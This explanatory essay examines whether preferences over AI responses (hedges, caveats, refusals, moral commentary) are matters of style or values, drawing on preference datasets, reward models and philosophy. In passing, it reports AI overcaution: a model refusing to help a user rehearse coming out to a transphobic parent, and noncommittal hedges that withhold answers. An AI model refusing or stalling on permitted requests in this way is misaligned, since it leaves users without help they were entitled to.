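# Stylistic preferences over AI responses that encode values

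## How preferences over AI responses are collected and sorted

People disagree about how AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini should answer the same request. They differ, for example, on whether an answer should be definite or spell out the uncertainty, and on whether a warning is welcome or tiresome. Developers collect large numbers of these judgments and train their assistants on them. Researchers often classify the disagreements as matters of style, along with preferences about length and bullet points. A competing view is that many of these disagreements express values, meaning views about how an assistant should treat people, who should decide and which risks are acceptable.

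Suppose a person wants to leave a job tomorrow without working the notice period, and asks an assistant for a short resignation letter and whether the employer will sue. One response contains the letter and a statement that the employer will not sue. Another contains the same letter and a statement that the employer "probably" will not sue. It also has two more sentences, a warning that the person may lose a reference and a remark that leaving so suddenly is unfair to colleagues. The longer response therefore has a hedge (wording that lowers the stated certainty of a claim), a caveat (an added warning about risk) and moral commentary (a judgment of the user's conduct as right or wrong).

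People click one of the same two buttons for different reasons. Someone who picks the short response may simply like short responses, as a matter of taste or ease of reading. This is a style preference, held for its own sake. But the same person may have read the contract that morning and not need the warning. This is better called a context preference, because it comes from their circumstances. Or they may think that the decision to quit, risks included, belongs to whoever is quitting, and that nobody asked for a verdict on it. This is a value preference. Reasons for picking the longer response vary just as much. One person may know nothing about employment law, and another may be convinced that anyone who gives advice owes the listener a warning.

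Disputes over value preferences of this sort usually turn on autonomy, risk or paternalism. Autonomy is a person's authority and ability to make decisions about their own life. An attitude to risk is a view of how much chance of harm is worth accepting for a given benefit (people may hold one view about their own risks and a stricter one about risks to others). Paternalism is, roughly, overriding a person's choice for that person's own good, and the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a more exact account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On Dworkin's analysis, X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting Z when three conditions hold:

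- Z, or its omission, interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
- X acts without Y's consent.
- X acts only because X believes that this will make Y better off, keep Y from becoming worse off, or otherwise serve Y's good.

Dworkin prefers a definition of paternalism that leaves open whether a given case is justified. A developer that trains its assistant to withhold the resignation letter to spare users a lost reference fits the conditions fairly well. Withholding it for the colleagues' sake does not fit, because the motive is not the user's own welfare. A warning attached to a complete letter is harder to classify, since the user can ignore it and it is debatable whether it interferes with anything, and a user who asked for warnings has consented to them.

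### Preference datasets and reward models

Choices between AI responses are usually recorded in preference datasets. Each row contains a prompt, two or more responses (normally generated by language models), and the judgment of a rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user. Some datasets also include the strength of the preference or separate scores for each response, but few include the rater's reason.

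Developers use these rows to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward. The most common recipe is the Bradley-Terry model. It ties the rewards of responses A and B to the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 in favour of A raises this to about 73%, and a gap of 2 to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the assistant to produce responses that earn high rewards, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

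Only the gap between the two rewards enters the formula. The best-fitting gap is zero if every rater finds A and B about equally good, but it is also zero if half the raters strongly want the warning and the other half strongly object to it. With a single number per response, indifference therefore looks the same as strong disagreement.

For a long time this seemed a small loss, because developers took disagreement to be mostly error. That assumption makes sense for many labelling tasks, where raters get tired, misread the instructions or press the wrong key. If the item has a correct label, developers can deal with these errors by collecting several judgments and keeping the majority's. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for unwanted variation that hides a true label, and "signal" for disagreement that arises because raters must draw on their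 own beliefs and experience to do the task. Disagreement over the two resignation letters looks much more like signal. Majority voting treats both kinds the same way, so a three-to-one vote produces the same training label as a four-to-none vote.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) points out that a pairwise choice shows neither why a rater chose a response nor how strongly they preferred it, so even keeping every vote would not recover the raters' reasons. The format also gives raters no way to separate what they personally like from what they think is good for the public. The paper argues that RLHF treats feedback the same way whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference.

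### Six datasets

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from a few collections of preferences, and their differences affect what we can learn from them.

PRISM is the most international. Its 1,500 participants were English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, with census-representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States. They talked with 21 language models, often about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and compared the responses. In a survey, they also described in their own words how an AI model ought to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed these written answers, which averaged about 40 words.

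Like PRISM, Community Alignment instructed raters to start conversations guided by their values, but it generated the responses differently. One model wrote four candidates at a time and was instructed to make them reflect diverse values. The dataset records which rater made each choice and, for some choices, the rater's written explanation.

HH-RLHF comes from Anthropic's 2022 work on training a "helpful and harmless" assistant, and includes many requests for help with something harmful. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors type whatever they like and vote between two models' answers. The site also uses these votes to rank models, and the ranking is widely used.

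MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are useful because several people judged each pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged four times by raters from a pool of 189. Raters marked which response was better, or a tie, and whether the difference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters, from a pool of roughly 1,000 people in the United States, scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The preference is the difference between the two responses' scores.

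### Sorting the disagreements by cause

The original releases of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contained only aggregated judgments, and HelpSteer2's makers had removed pairs with high disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2025) obtained the individual judgments and studied the pairs that such filtering discards. They counted a pair as diverging when raters disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs on which every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

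They also tested whether reward models detect disagreement between raters. Using a small Llama model as the base, they trained Bradley-Terry reward models on majority labels and, separately, on every individual label. They then used small reward gaps to identify the pairs raters disagreed on among 500 held-out examples. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and training on every individual label did not help. The gaps were about as wide on divisive pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, so an assistant trained on these rewards would learn one side's answer with undue confidence. A modified reward model, which represents disagreement by predicting both an average reward for each response and a spread around it, did better but was still a weak detector, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2.

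To find out why raters diverged, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed the causes. Three of them then independently applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset, without input from the raters. A pair could have several causes. Their agreement on the complete set of causes, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. On a measure that gives credit for partly overlapping sets, it was 0.68 and 0.62. This agreement is moderate, and the three often differed about why the raters had diverged, even though they had worked on the same list.

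The final list has ten categories in four classes. Each percentage is the share of diverging pairs that a category affected, and the percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair can fall into more than one category.

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
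| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Four categories: safety, capabilities, complying versus refusing, one refusal versus another | 4% to 20% each | 0% to 4% each |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

By these numbers, verbosity is the leading cause of disagreement in both datasets, and they seem to support calling most disagreement stylistic. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences explain most of it, and rater error much less. The samples are too small for fine comparisons between categories, but the large share for style is unlikely to be due to chance.

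The taxonomy defines response style as differences where an individual's tastes, "rather than content", drive the preference, but some of its style categories cover more than taste. It "style" category includes complexity, for example, which it explains by users' different backgrounds and goals. A beginner who wants a simpler account of Schrödinger's cat is expressing a context preference rather than a taste. The example given for verbosity also mixes style with content. Someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and gets either 356 words of factors to consider or 53 words saying that it depends on the recipient. The responses differ in how much they help with the decision as well as in length, and a rater could care about the help without minding the length.

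None of the four classes is called "values", but refusals come closest. In discussing refusals, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that judgments of offensiveness and social acceptability vary with a person's background and identity. One of their safety examples is a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, and the other rejects physical discipline as unacceptable. Raters could hardly choose between the two without some view about the treatment of animals. Because values appear in the examples but have no class of their own, a table of frequencies cannot show how common they are.

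Other schemes draw different distinctions, but none is definitive. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which deals with labelling in general, traces disagreement to the data, the task or the annotator, and stresses that the three interact. It places all kinds of rater preference under the annotator. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* covers only safety judgments, but in more depth. It describes models that infer each rater's working rules about safety from that rater's labels alone, with over 80% accuracy. The models are meant to separate raters who read an unclear instruction differently from raters who have different safety priorities, which is close to the distinction between context and values.

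### Finding features without a list

Zhang and colleagues had to read pairs one by one, which limits the sample. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an algorithm to find how responses differ across whole datasets. It covers seven, including PRISM, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF and LMArena. Questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, are removed first because correctness would otherwise dominate the preferences.

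1. A standard language tool turns each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's leaves a list that represents how the two differ. Nobody can read such a list directly.

2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from a short menu of ingredients. The menu has 32 entries for each dataset, and on average only four may be active for any one pair. The restriction pushes each entry towards a single recognisable contrast. An entry's sign shows which of the two responses has more of it.

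3. A large language model reads five pairs on which an entry is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A further model, given only the description, then marks which response fits it better in 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the description if these marks correlate significantly with the entry's actual values. The result is a response feature, a describable property in which two responses differ.

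4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the raters' choices:

   P(A chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model, z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. Because the equation includes ℓ, β describes how the feature relates to raters' choices among pairs with similar differences in length. Without ℓ, the β for any feature that makes responses longer would also reflect raters' general preference for long responses.

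Movva and colleagues report the result as a change in win rate. On LMArena, for example, headings, lists and bold type are associated with a predicted win rate 19 points higher, with length held constant. The features achieve about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. On Community Alignment, the researchers also compared the features with raters' own explanations, which the method had never used. In 60% of 5,000 pairs, the explanation matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

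The first three steps do not use the raters' choices, so they show what a dataset can measure before those choices are analyzed. If no pair of responses in a dataset differs in its warnings, the dataset cannot show disagreement about warnings, however strongly its raters feel about them. The responses in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Those in Community Alignment are fairly uniform in manner and differ in content, such as whether they bring up environmental issues or social justice.

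Movva and colleagues note that these effects are correlations. A feature may predict choices because raters care about it, or because it tends to occur with something else they care about. Controlling for length rules out only one such alternative. Responses in Community Alignment that emphasise sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower, probably because raters preferred relevant answers, not because they were hostile to environmental concerns. Among the raters, 75% place themselves in the political centre or on the left, and when the researchers looked at the pairs, sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. The opposite mistake is also possible, where an apparent preference about formatting reflects a value.

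The regression above gives one effect for a whole dataset. To study disagreement between people, Movva and colleagues let the effect differ between raters and measure how much it varies. On Community Alignment, the most divisive feature by a wide margin is the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Most raters dislike paragraphs, but an estimated 18% prefer them.

They regard this as a good candidate for personalization, in which an assistant adapts to the individual user, because giving paragraphs to someone who likes them poses little risk to anybody. They think political and value-laden features are different, because an assistant that adapts to those may lead users into echo chambers, so they recommend personalizing a chosen set of low-risk features. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a related proposal, "personalisation within bounds", under which people may tune a model to their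 liking within rules set by a community. Both proposals require somebody to decide which preferences users can safely control. That is easy for paragraphs and lists but harder for confidence and warmth. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) class confidence and warmth as style in *EVALUESTEER*, a test of how well reward models adapt to users. A developer who sorted preferences that way could let users adjust hedging as freely as bullet points.

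## When a preference about manner is also a value: the argument and its tests

Treating hedges like bullet points would be a mistake if the following argument is right. It has four premises:

1. People call hedges, directness (answering or recommending outright), caveats, refusals and moral commentary matters of style, because these features seem to leave the substance of an answer unchanged.
2. Changing these features changes who decides, who bears the risk of error, or what the assistant treats as its business.
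3. Some people prefer one version to another for that reason.
4. A preference held for that reason is a value preference.

If the premises hold, a developer who sorts disagreements by response feature will misclassify some of them. The developer will group people who find warnings tedious with people who think that nobody should be warning them. This conclusion is fairly modest, since it leaves open how many disagreements are misclassified. Even so, each premise faces a serious objection, and some premises need to be narrowed.

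### Manner and substance

Recent research still shows the habit that premise 1 describes. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when AI judges rate answers to questions about images, they can favour longer and more hedged answers even when the content drawn from the image stays the same. The researchers then examined VLFeedback, a preference dataset rated by the AI model GPT-4V, and kept only pairs of similar length. Hedging expressions appeared 1.48 times as often in the preferred responses, which the paper describes as a preference for "linguistic style beyond length". Because a model produced the ratings, they are not evidence of what people value, but the paper's description shows that the researchers treat hedging as style. They counted "likely" as a hedging expression, yet a caption stating that the man in the picture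 is likely a waiter makes a weaker claim than one stating that he is a waiter, so it is odd to call the difference purely stylistic.

Premise 1 is too broad, because careful researchers do not call all these features style. Zhang and colleagues put refusals in a separate class, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used cautionary phrases as a rough measure of safety. The premise describes hedging and directness well, but refusals much less well. A separate class for refusals does not solve the problem, though, because value-laden differences also appear under other labels, as the necklace example did under "verbosity".

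The label rests on an old idea that substance is what someone says and style is how they say it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *The Status of Style* (1975) that this is wrong even for literature. Suppose two historians write about the same period in equally plain prose, one in terms of military conflicts and the other in terms of social changes. They differ in what they say, yet Goodman counts this as a difference of style as real as any difference in wording. He resolves the apparent contradiction by changing the level of description. Renaissance battles and Renaissance arts are different subjects, but writing about either one is a way of writing about the Renaissance.

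The same reasoning applies to AI responses. When an assistant tells a user "you may lose a reference", it makes a claim that is either true or false. The habit of adding such sentences is a way of answering people who want to quit their jobs. Goodman defines style as those features of what a work says, exemplifies or expresses that are characteristic of an author, period, place or school. An assistant's habitual caveats fit that definition rather well, and they are also content. So even if a developer is right to call them style, it doesn't follow that they have no effect on the substance.

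*Style and information*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, similarly argues that style is "intertwined with what the information is", in response to critics who dismissed early RLHF as "just style transfer".

Goodman's essay gives the argument only limited support. It is about works of art, and *Goodman on the concept of style* (2000) raises conceptual difficulties for its definition of style. More importantly, Goodman still distinguishes style from subject. We don't need exact synonyms to separate the two. It is enough that what is said can vary independently of how it is said, and "very nearly the same" thing can often be said in very different ways. A defender of the usual division between style and content could build on that, since experimenters can, for instance, hold an assistant's verdict fixed and vary the moral remarks around it. Goodman's example of the historians shows only that we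 can't infer that something leaves the content unaffected just because it is a matter of style.

### Who decides, and who is to blame

Premise 2 is easiest to see with a refusal, where the assistant decides what the user will get. When the assistant adds moral commentary, it treats the user's conduct as its business. The premise is harder to see with directness, because a softer answer can look like the same answer in kinder words.

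*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares replies from an online advice community with language models' replies to the same posts. One post described a partner who monitored the writer's location and restricted her friendships. The top community reply began, "This is textbook abuse. Leave." The model's reply asked whether she had tried an open conversation about how his behaviour made her feel. Across the posts, the models used the vocabulary of red flags about as often as the community did but did not prescribe the same solutions. The study did not match the replies for content, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tone. It does show how easily a change that looks like softening becomes a change of advice, in this case from leaving the partner to talking with him.

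The obvious reply is that the user decides in either case. She can ignore a recommendation or a warning, and she bears the loss from a bad answer however the assistant phrased it. On this view, only refusals change who decides, and even then she can go elsewhere.

Much of this is right, but a hedge can change who is to blame for a loss without changing the loss itself. If the employer in the resignation case does sue, the statement that it "will not" was false, but the statement that it "probably" would not may have been reasonable. The user pays the same legal costs either way, but the hedge has moved some of the responsibility for relying on the answer from the assistant's developer to the user. Influence over a decision also comes in degrees. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people, has a category for responses that preserve the user's autonomy, and one of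 its examples is "This is ultimately your decision to make." A coding scheme cannot show that the sentence has any effect, since a user may read it and still do whatever the assistant suggested two lines earlier. Premise 2 is therefore secure for refusals, but for hedges and caveats it depends on how users react.

Politeness theory offers one reason why people might mind words they are free to ignore. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, tried to explain why polite speech takes similar forms in unrelated languages. Their central concept is face, the public self-image that a person claims in dealing with others. Criticism and disapproval threaten positive face, which is the wish for others to approve of that image. Advice, reminders and warnings threaten negative face, the wish to act without interference, because they press the hearer to do something or refrain from it, even when the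 speaker has no power to enforce anything. In this sense, a caveat is an imposition even if the reader can skip it in two seconds.

Speakers reduce such threats by softening what they say. The eLanguages teaching page *social interaction and face* gives the example of someone at a bus stop who has no money. "Give me some money!" and "I'm sorry to trouble you, but could I possibly borrow some money until tomorrow?" ask for much the same thing, but by apologizing and saying "possibly", the speaker acknowledges that the other person may refuse. Assistants face the same problem when they refuse a request. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that a refusal threatens both kinds of face, since it rejects what the user expected and blocks what the user was trying to do.

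The theory also complicates the argument. It treats a hedge as a courtesy and a warning as an intrusion, so a person with a strong wish to be left alone might welcome "you could consider leaving" and object to "be careful". Anyone who lumps hedges and caveats together as caution will misread that person. And face is not authority: an assistant can refuse so graciously that the user feels respected, and the user still goes without the answer. (Other scholars doubt that the theory holds across cultures, which matters for a product with users everywhere.)

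### Whether people choose for that reason

People say they care about such things, and some of their complaints about AI have nothing to do with length or layout. In the written PRISM answers, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 18% of participants opposed AI that tries to influence its users. Some worried about bias, but others wanted the AI to "leave the decision to the human". Another 11% mentioned guardrails, and of these 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and the rest were mixed. One participant called warnings, guardrails and refusals "concerntrolling", and described a model's refusal to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

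Chen and colleagues compared 1,396 PRISM participants' stated priorities with their later ratings of responses. The researchers built a simple text measure, such as a count of cautionary phrases, for each of seven attributes, including safety and helpfulness. When participants gave an attribute higher priority, their ratings did not, on average, depend detectably more on its text measure. But they did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on that attribute. Stated priorities are therefore related to ratings, but simple text measures are a poor way to detect the relationship.

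A more radical objection to premise 3 is that the rater may have no settled preference, and so no reason for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for PRISM participants who had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. One participant scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 one time and 54 another. The researchers suggest that the answer can seem either balanced or evasive, and that the score depended on which impression was stronger in the rater's mind at the time. They call this a constructed preference, meaning one that a person forms on the spot. Another participant scored an exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers attribute to having no preference at all. Of 44 exact repeats with scores at least 15 points apart, they classified 25 as showing no real preference,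 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as task confusion and 1 as a genuine view that had not yet settled.

These 44 cases can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. In the wider set they came from, 136 of 683 pairs of nearly identical items (20%) had scores that far apart. That pooled figure makes the raters look more consistent than they were individually, since the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs.

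Premise 3 still holds, because it needs only some people to sometimes choose for the stated reason. The Kanye rater seems to have wavered between valuing balance and disliking evasion. Both are views about how an assistant should treat a question, and a person can hold both without having decided which matters more. The objection does rule out inferring a settled conviction from a single score.

### From a reason to a value

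Someone could accept all this and still reject premise 4. A person may be irritated by every warning yet believe, on reflection, that warnings are a sensible policy, and that irritation looks like temperament rather than a value. And if wanting to be left alone is enough for a value, then wanting short answers could be one too, since long answers waste people's time and people ought to respect each other's time. A definition that counts every preference as a value can't distinguish values from other preferences.

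The solution is to require that a value preference rest on a view, which, unlike an irritation, commits its holder beyond their own case. Someone who objects to a warning because they think the decision belongs to the person making it has to say the same about another adult in the same position, or explain the difference. Someone who just hates warnings has no such obligation. Premise 4 therefore holds when the person endorses the reason, but not when the reason merely moves them. The drawback is that fewer preferences will qualify.

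### Evidence, reason and stance

The claim that a response feature encodes a value can mean three quite different things.

Saying that a stylistic preference encodes a value may mean only that the preference is statistical evidence of the value. Suppose a survey found that people who switch off disclaimers are more likely to oppose compulsory seat belts. A developer could then guess users' politics from their settings with some success. But the correlation wouldn't show why any particular person switched the disclaimers off, and many may have done it to save space. It would be compatible with a division between style and values, just as a correlation between age and font size would be.

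The reason claim, that some people choose the feature because of a value, is stronger, and it is the one the four premises support. It means that a developer can't separate style from values by sorting features. The developer could still sort by reason, finding out why each person chose as they did and classifying the same click as style for one person and values for another. Mixed motives complicate this, since a person can resent warnings and also have a small screen. The reason claim doesn't rule out separating those motives and classifying each one, though this may be very hard in practice.

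On the stance claim, the feature itself takes a position on how to treat the user, so that no rewording can remove the value. Refusals on moral or safety grounds are the best candidates. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes them as embedding "moral and ethical judgments". Li and colleagues distinguish refusals that appeal to the developer's policy from refusals that appeal to ethics. An assistant that switches from "that would be wrong" to "my guidelines do not allow it" stops accusing the user and points to the developer's rules instead. That may well matter to the user. But the assistant still withholds what the user asked for, on the view that withholding it is right, and an assistant that gave up that view would simply have to answer. (A refusal because the assistant cannot open a file is different, and takes no such position.)

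Only the stance claim also threatens sorting by reason. A rater might compare a refusal with a full answer and pick the refusal because it is shorter and better written. The rater's reason is pure taste, so the choice is classed as style. But a developer who trains on it as a harmless matter of style will teach the assistant to withhold things. Classing the choice under values instead would attribute to the rater a view about withholding that the rater does not have. A partition that puts each disagreement wholly under style or values has to leave out either the rater's stylistic motive or the fact that the thing chosen is not stylistic.

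How much this weakens the division depends on how many features are stances. An AI can use the word "probably" just to describe the state of the evidence, without taking a position on how to treat anybody. If refusals and moral verdicts are the only clear cases of stances, most of the division could survive.

### Telling style, context and value apart

The same click can come from taste, circumstances or conviction, so sorting preferences by reason requires finding out which one was behind it. Five questions help, though none is decisive.

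One test is whether the preference survives rewording. Someone who objects only to the manner of a warning should be content once it is brief and courteous. If they still object, they probably object to being warned at all. A preference that disappears may have been a matter of taste, or it may never have been firm. Ghafouri and colleagues found that when the same rater scored the harmfulness of two requests with equivalent meanings, the scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17% of cases.

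*Does the preference carry over to new situations?* A context preference should change when the person's task or knowledge changes. Tastes and values should both persist, so this question cannot separate them. Chen and colleagues found that raters penalised refusals and AI disclaimers less in conversations about controversial topics. For most features measured, the weight given to a feature varied at least as much across one person's conversations as it did between people. Establishing that a preference carries over therefore takes many conversations.

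Some of that variation is plain inconsistency. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a single reversal in a new situation does not prove that a preference depends on context.

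*Would the person want it for others?* This question best separates taste from value. Few people mind how a stranger's answers are formatted, but someone who thinks assistants should not lecture adults will usually want them to stop lecturing other adults too.

*What would they give up for it?* The answer mostly measures how strong the preference is, and people will give up a lot for a mere taste. It is more informative if the trade serves one motive at the expense of another. A longer answer with no warnings, for example, serves a dislike of warnings at the expense of brevity.

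*What reason do they offer?* Asking people is the most direct method, but it is less reliable than it looks. PRISM participants rated how much each attribute had influenced their choice. Chen and colleagues found that these reasons closely matched how participants perceived the chosen response, but had little relation to its measurable features. People who chose a response for being helpful did tend to find it helpful, but their answers didn't show what made it seem helpful. Of the features the researchers measured, length had the strongest association with ratings, and the survey never asked about it. Raters can also use the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. More specific remarks are a better guide, since participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations did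 give length less weight in their ratings.

### Three people who want the disclaimers gone

Suppose three people each ask an assistant how much ibuprofen an adult can take in a day. The answer ends with sixty words about consulting a doctor, and all three would prefer it without them. One is a surgeon, another is reading on a small phone, and the third resents being protected. The table lists the answers one might expect from each.

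| Question | Surgeon | Phone reader | Person who resents protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a three-word disclaimer do? | Yes, though it is still useless | Yes | No |
| What about a tax question, on a laptop? | Wants the caveats back | No longer minds them | Still objects |
| Should others get the disclaimer? | Patients should, colleagues should not | No opinion | No adult should |
| Would a longer answer be a fair price for removing it? | Probably not | No | Yes |
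| Why remove it? | "I know this already" | "I have to scroll past it" | "What I take is my decision" |

The surgeon has a context preference, which applies only within the surgeon's expertise. The third person has a value preference. The phone reader is harder to place. The preference is for ease of reading, which suggests style, but it goes away on a laptop, which suggests context. Neither answer suggests a value, so the choice between them matters little for the argument.

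The surgeon wants patients to keep the disclaimer, which is itself a mildly paternalistic view about who needs protecting. So the surgeon holds a value that favours disclaimers, despite clicking to remove one. A reward model trained on the three clicks would learn only that this response is better without its last sixty words.

Suppose the third person's resentment vanished when the disclaimer began "You may well know this already". Politeness theory would then better explain the resentment, as a reaction to wording that threatened the person's face. The objection counts as a value preference only if it persists when the disclaimer is worded politely.

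By contrast, the argument fails for a preference for bullet lists. Turning a list into paragraphs with the same content hardly changes who decides or who bears a risk, so premise 2 is false. People who like lists also tend to want them for themselves, and would give them up for a clearer answer. An exception might be someone who likes lists because they set out the options side by side, while a paragraph tends to steer the reader towards one of them. But that person should be equally happy with a paragraph that lays out the options evenly, which suggests that they care about even treatment of the options rather than bullets.

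At the other extreme is a response stating that abortion should be legal. The position is the same whether the assistant states it bluntly or gently, in one line or ten. Raters who favour the response may agree with it, or may think that assistants should answer such questions openly. Those who reject it may disagree, or may believe that an assistant shouldn't take sides. All four kinds of rater have value preferences, but an argument against legal abortion would satisfy those who disagree with the response and annoy those who object to taking sides. A fifth rater might pick the response only because it is well written. That is a style preference by any of the five questions, but training on it would still push the assistant towards one side of the abortion dispute.

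## Hedged answers and definite answers

A hedge is harder to classify than a bullet list or a verdict on abortion, partly because people use the word for three different things. An assistant may hedge to report uncertainty about a fact. "The shop probably takes returns without a receipt" is a hedge of this sort if the assistant has good but incomplete evidence about the shop. It may also hedge out of courtesy, telling a student "you might want to look at the second paragraph again" after finding four spelling mistakes there. Or it may hedge to avoid committing itself, answering "that could depend on a number of factors" when it has enough information to say more. (An answer that depends on what the user wants is a separate matter, because more evidence about the world would not settle it.)

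The wording of a hedge often doesn't show whether the assistant is uncertain, being polite, or avoiding commitment. Suppose a tenant pastes in a lease, asks whether it allows a cat, and gets the reply "You might have a problem with clause 7." Perhaps clause 7 bans "livestock", which a court could read either way. Or perhaps it plainly bans all animals, and the assistant is either breaking the news gently or hedging because it avoids giving verdicts on legal documents. It usually helps to ask how likely the problem is. An uncertain assistant can give odds or a reason for doubt, a polite one will admit that the cat is not allowed, and one that is avoiding commitment will hedge again.

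The difference matters for the argument about values. Disliking a courtesy hedge may well be a matter of taste, since the hedge takes nothing away from a reader who knows the convention. But a noncommittal answer withholds something the assistant could have provided, so objecting to one is much like objecting to a refusal.

Researchers often count opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats together as hedging. *Clash of Languages* (2026) does this when it has an AI grader score hedging from 1 to 5 in answers that argue for a position. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses a more careful scheme, which counts words like "perhaps", "unclear", "however" and "usually" in four separate groups. The paper acknowledges that its count does not distinguish "may" meaning possibility from "may" meaning permission. A list of words also cannot distinguish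 hedges that express doubt from hedges that are there to be polite.

### How sure is sure enough

Even an assistant that reports its uncertainty honestly has to decide how confident it must be before it drops the "probably". If it hedged every claim that could be false, it would hedge nearly everything it says about the world. According to a long-running argument in the philosophy of science, evidence alone cannot determine how much confidence is enough.

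Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective, because by our moral standards a mistake about the drug would be far worse.

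Inductive risk, a term from Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that the role of values is to weigh the consequences of error. They have no bearing on whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, so wanting a drug to be safe is no reason to think that it is. In animal tests of a chemical such as dioxin, researchers who use a laxer standard of statistical significance miss fewer real harms but raise more false alarms. Unless they devise a better test, they can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Douglas adds that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative and act on them, so a mistaken statement can do damage. A mistaken answer from an AI assistant can also do damage when a user relies on it.

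A small calculation shows how this applies to a hedge. Two people ask whether a museum opens on Mondays, and the assistant's answer, yes, is right with probability p. If it answers flatly, the user sets off at once and loses L if the answer is wrong. If it hedges, the user first phones the museum, at a cost of D, and discovers any mistake in time. On average the flat answer costs (1 − p)L and the hedged answer costs D, so the flat answer is better when

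(1 − p)L < D

Let p be 0.95, and let the trouble of phoning count as 1. For someone who lives nearby, finding the door closed counts as 10. The average trouble from the flat answer is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, half that of phoning, so this user should want to hear "yes". For someone travelling from another city, a closed door counts as 40. The average is then 0.05 × 40 = 2, twice the trouble of phoning, so this user should want to hear "probably".

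The condition is equivalent to p > 1 − D/L. The local visitor should want definite answers whenever the assistant is more than 90% sure, and the traveller only when it is more than 97.5% sure. If the assistant is 95% sure, no single wording suits both people, even though its evidence is the same.

The example assumes that a check catches every mistake. If the phone call caught only half of them, it would save the traveller 1 on average but also cost 1, so the hedge would be worthless. The example also assumes that people check after a hedged answer but not after a flat one. In this example, a "probably" doesn't help someone who always checks or never does.

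### Different losses or different values

The two museum visitors do not disagree about anything, however, since each would want the other's answer if they swapped places. L differs between them because of where they live, so they have context preferences. The same may be true of many people who disagree about hedging. Inductive risk shows that the right threshold depends on how bad an error would be, but not that this differs between people because of their values.

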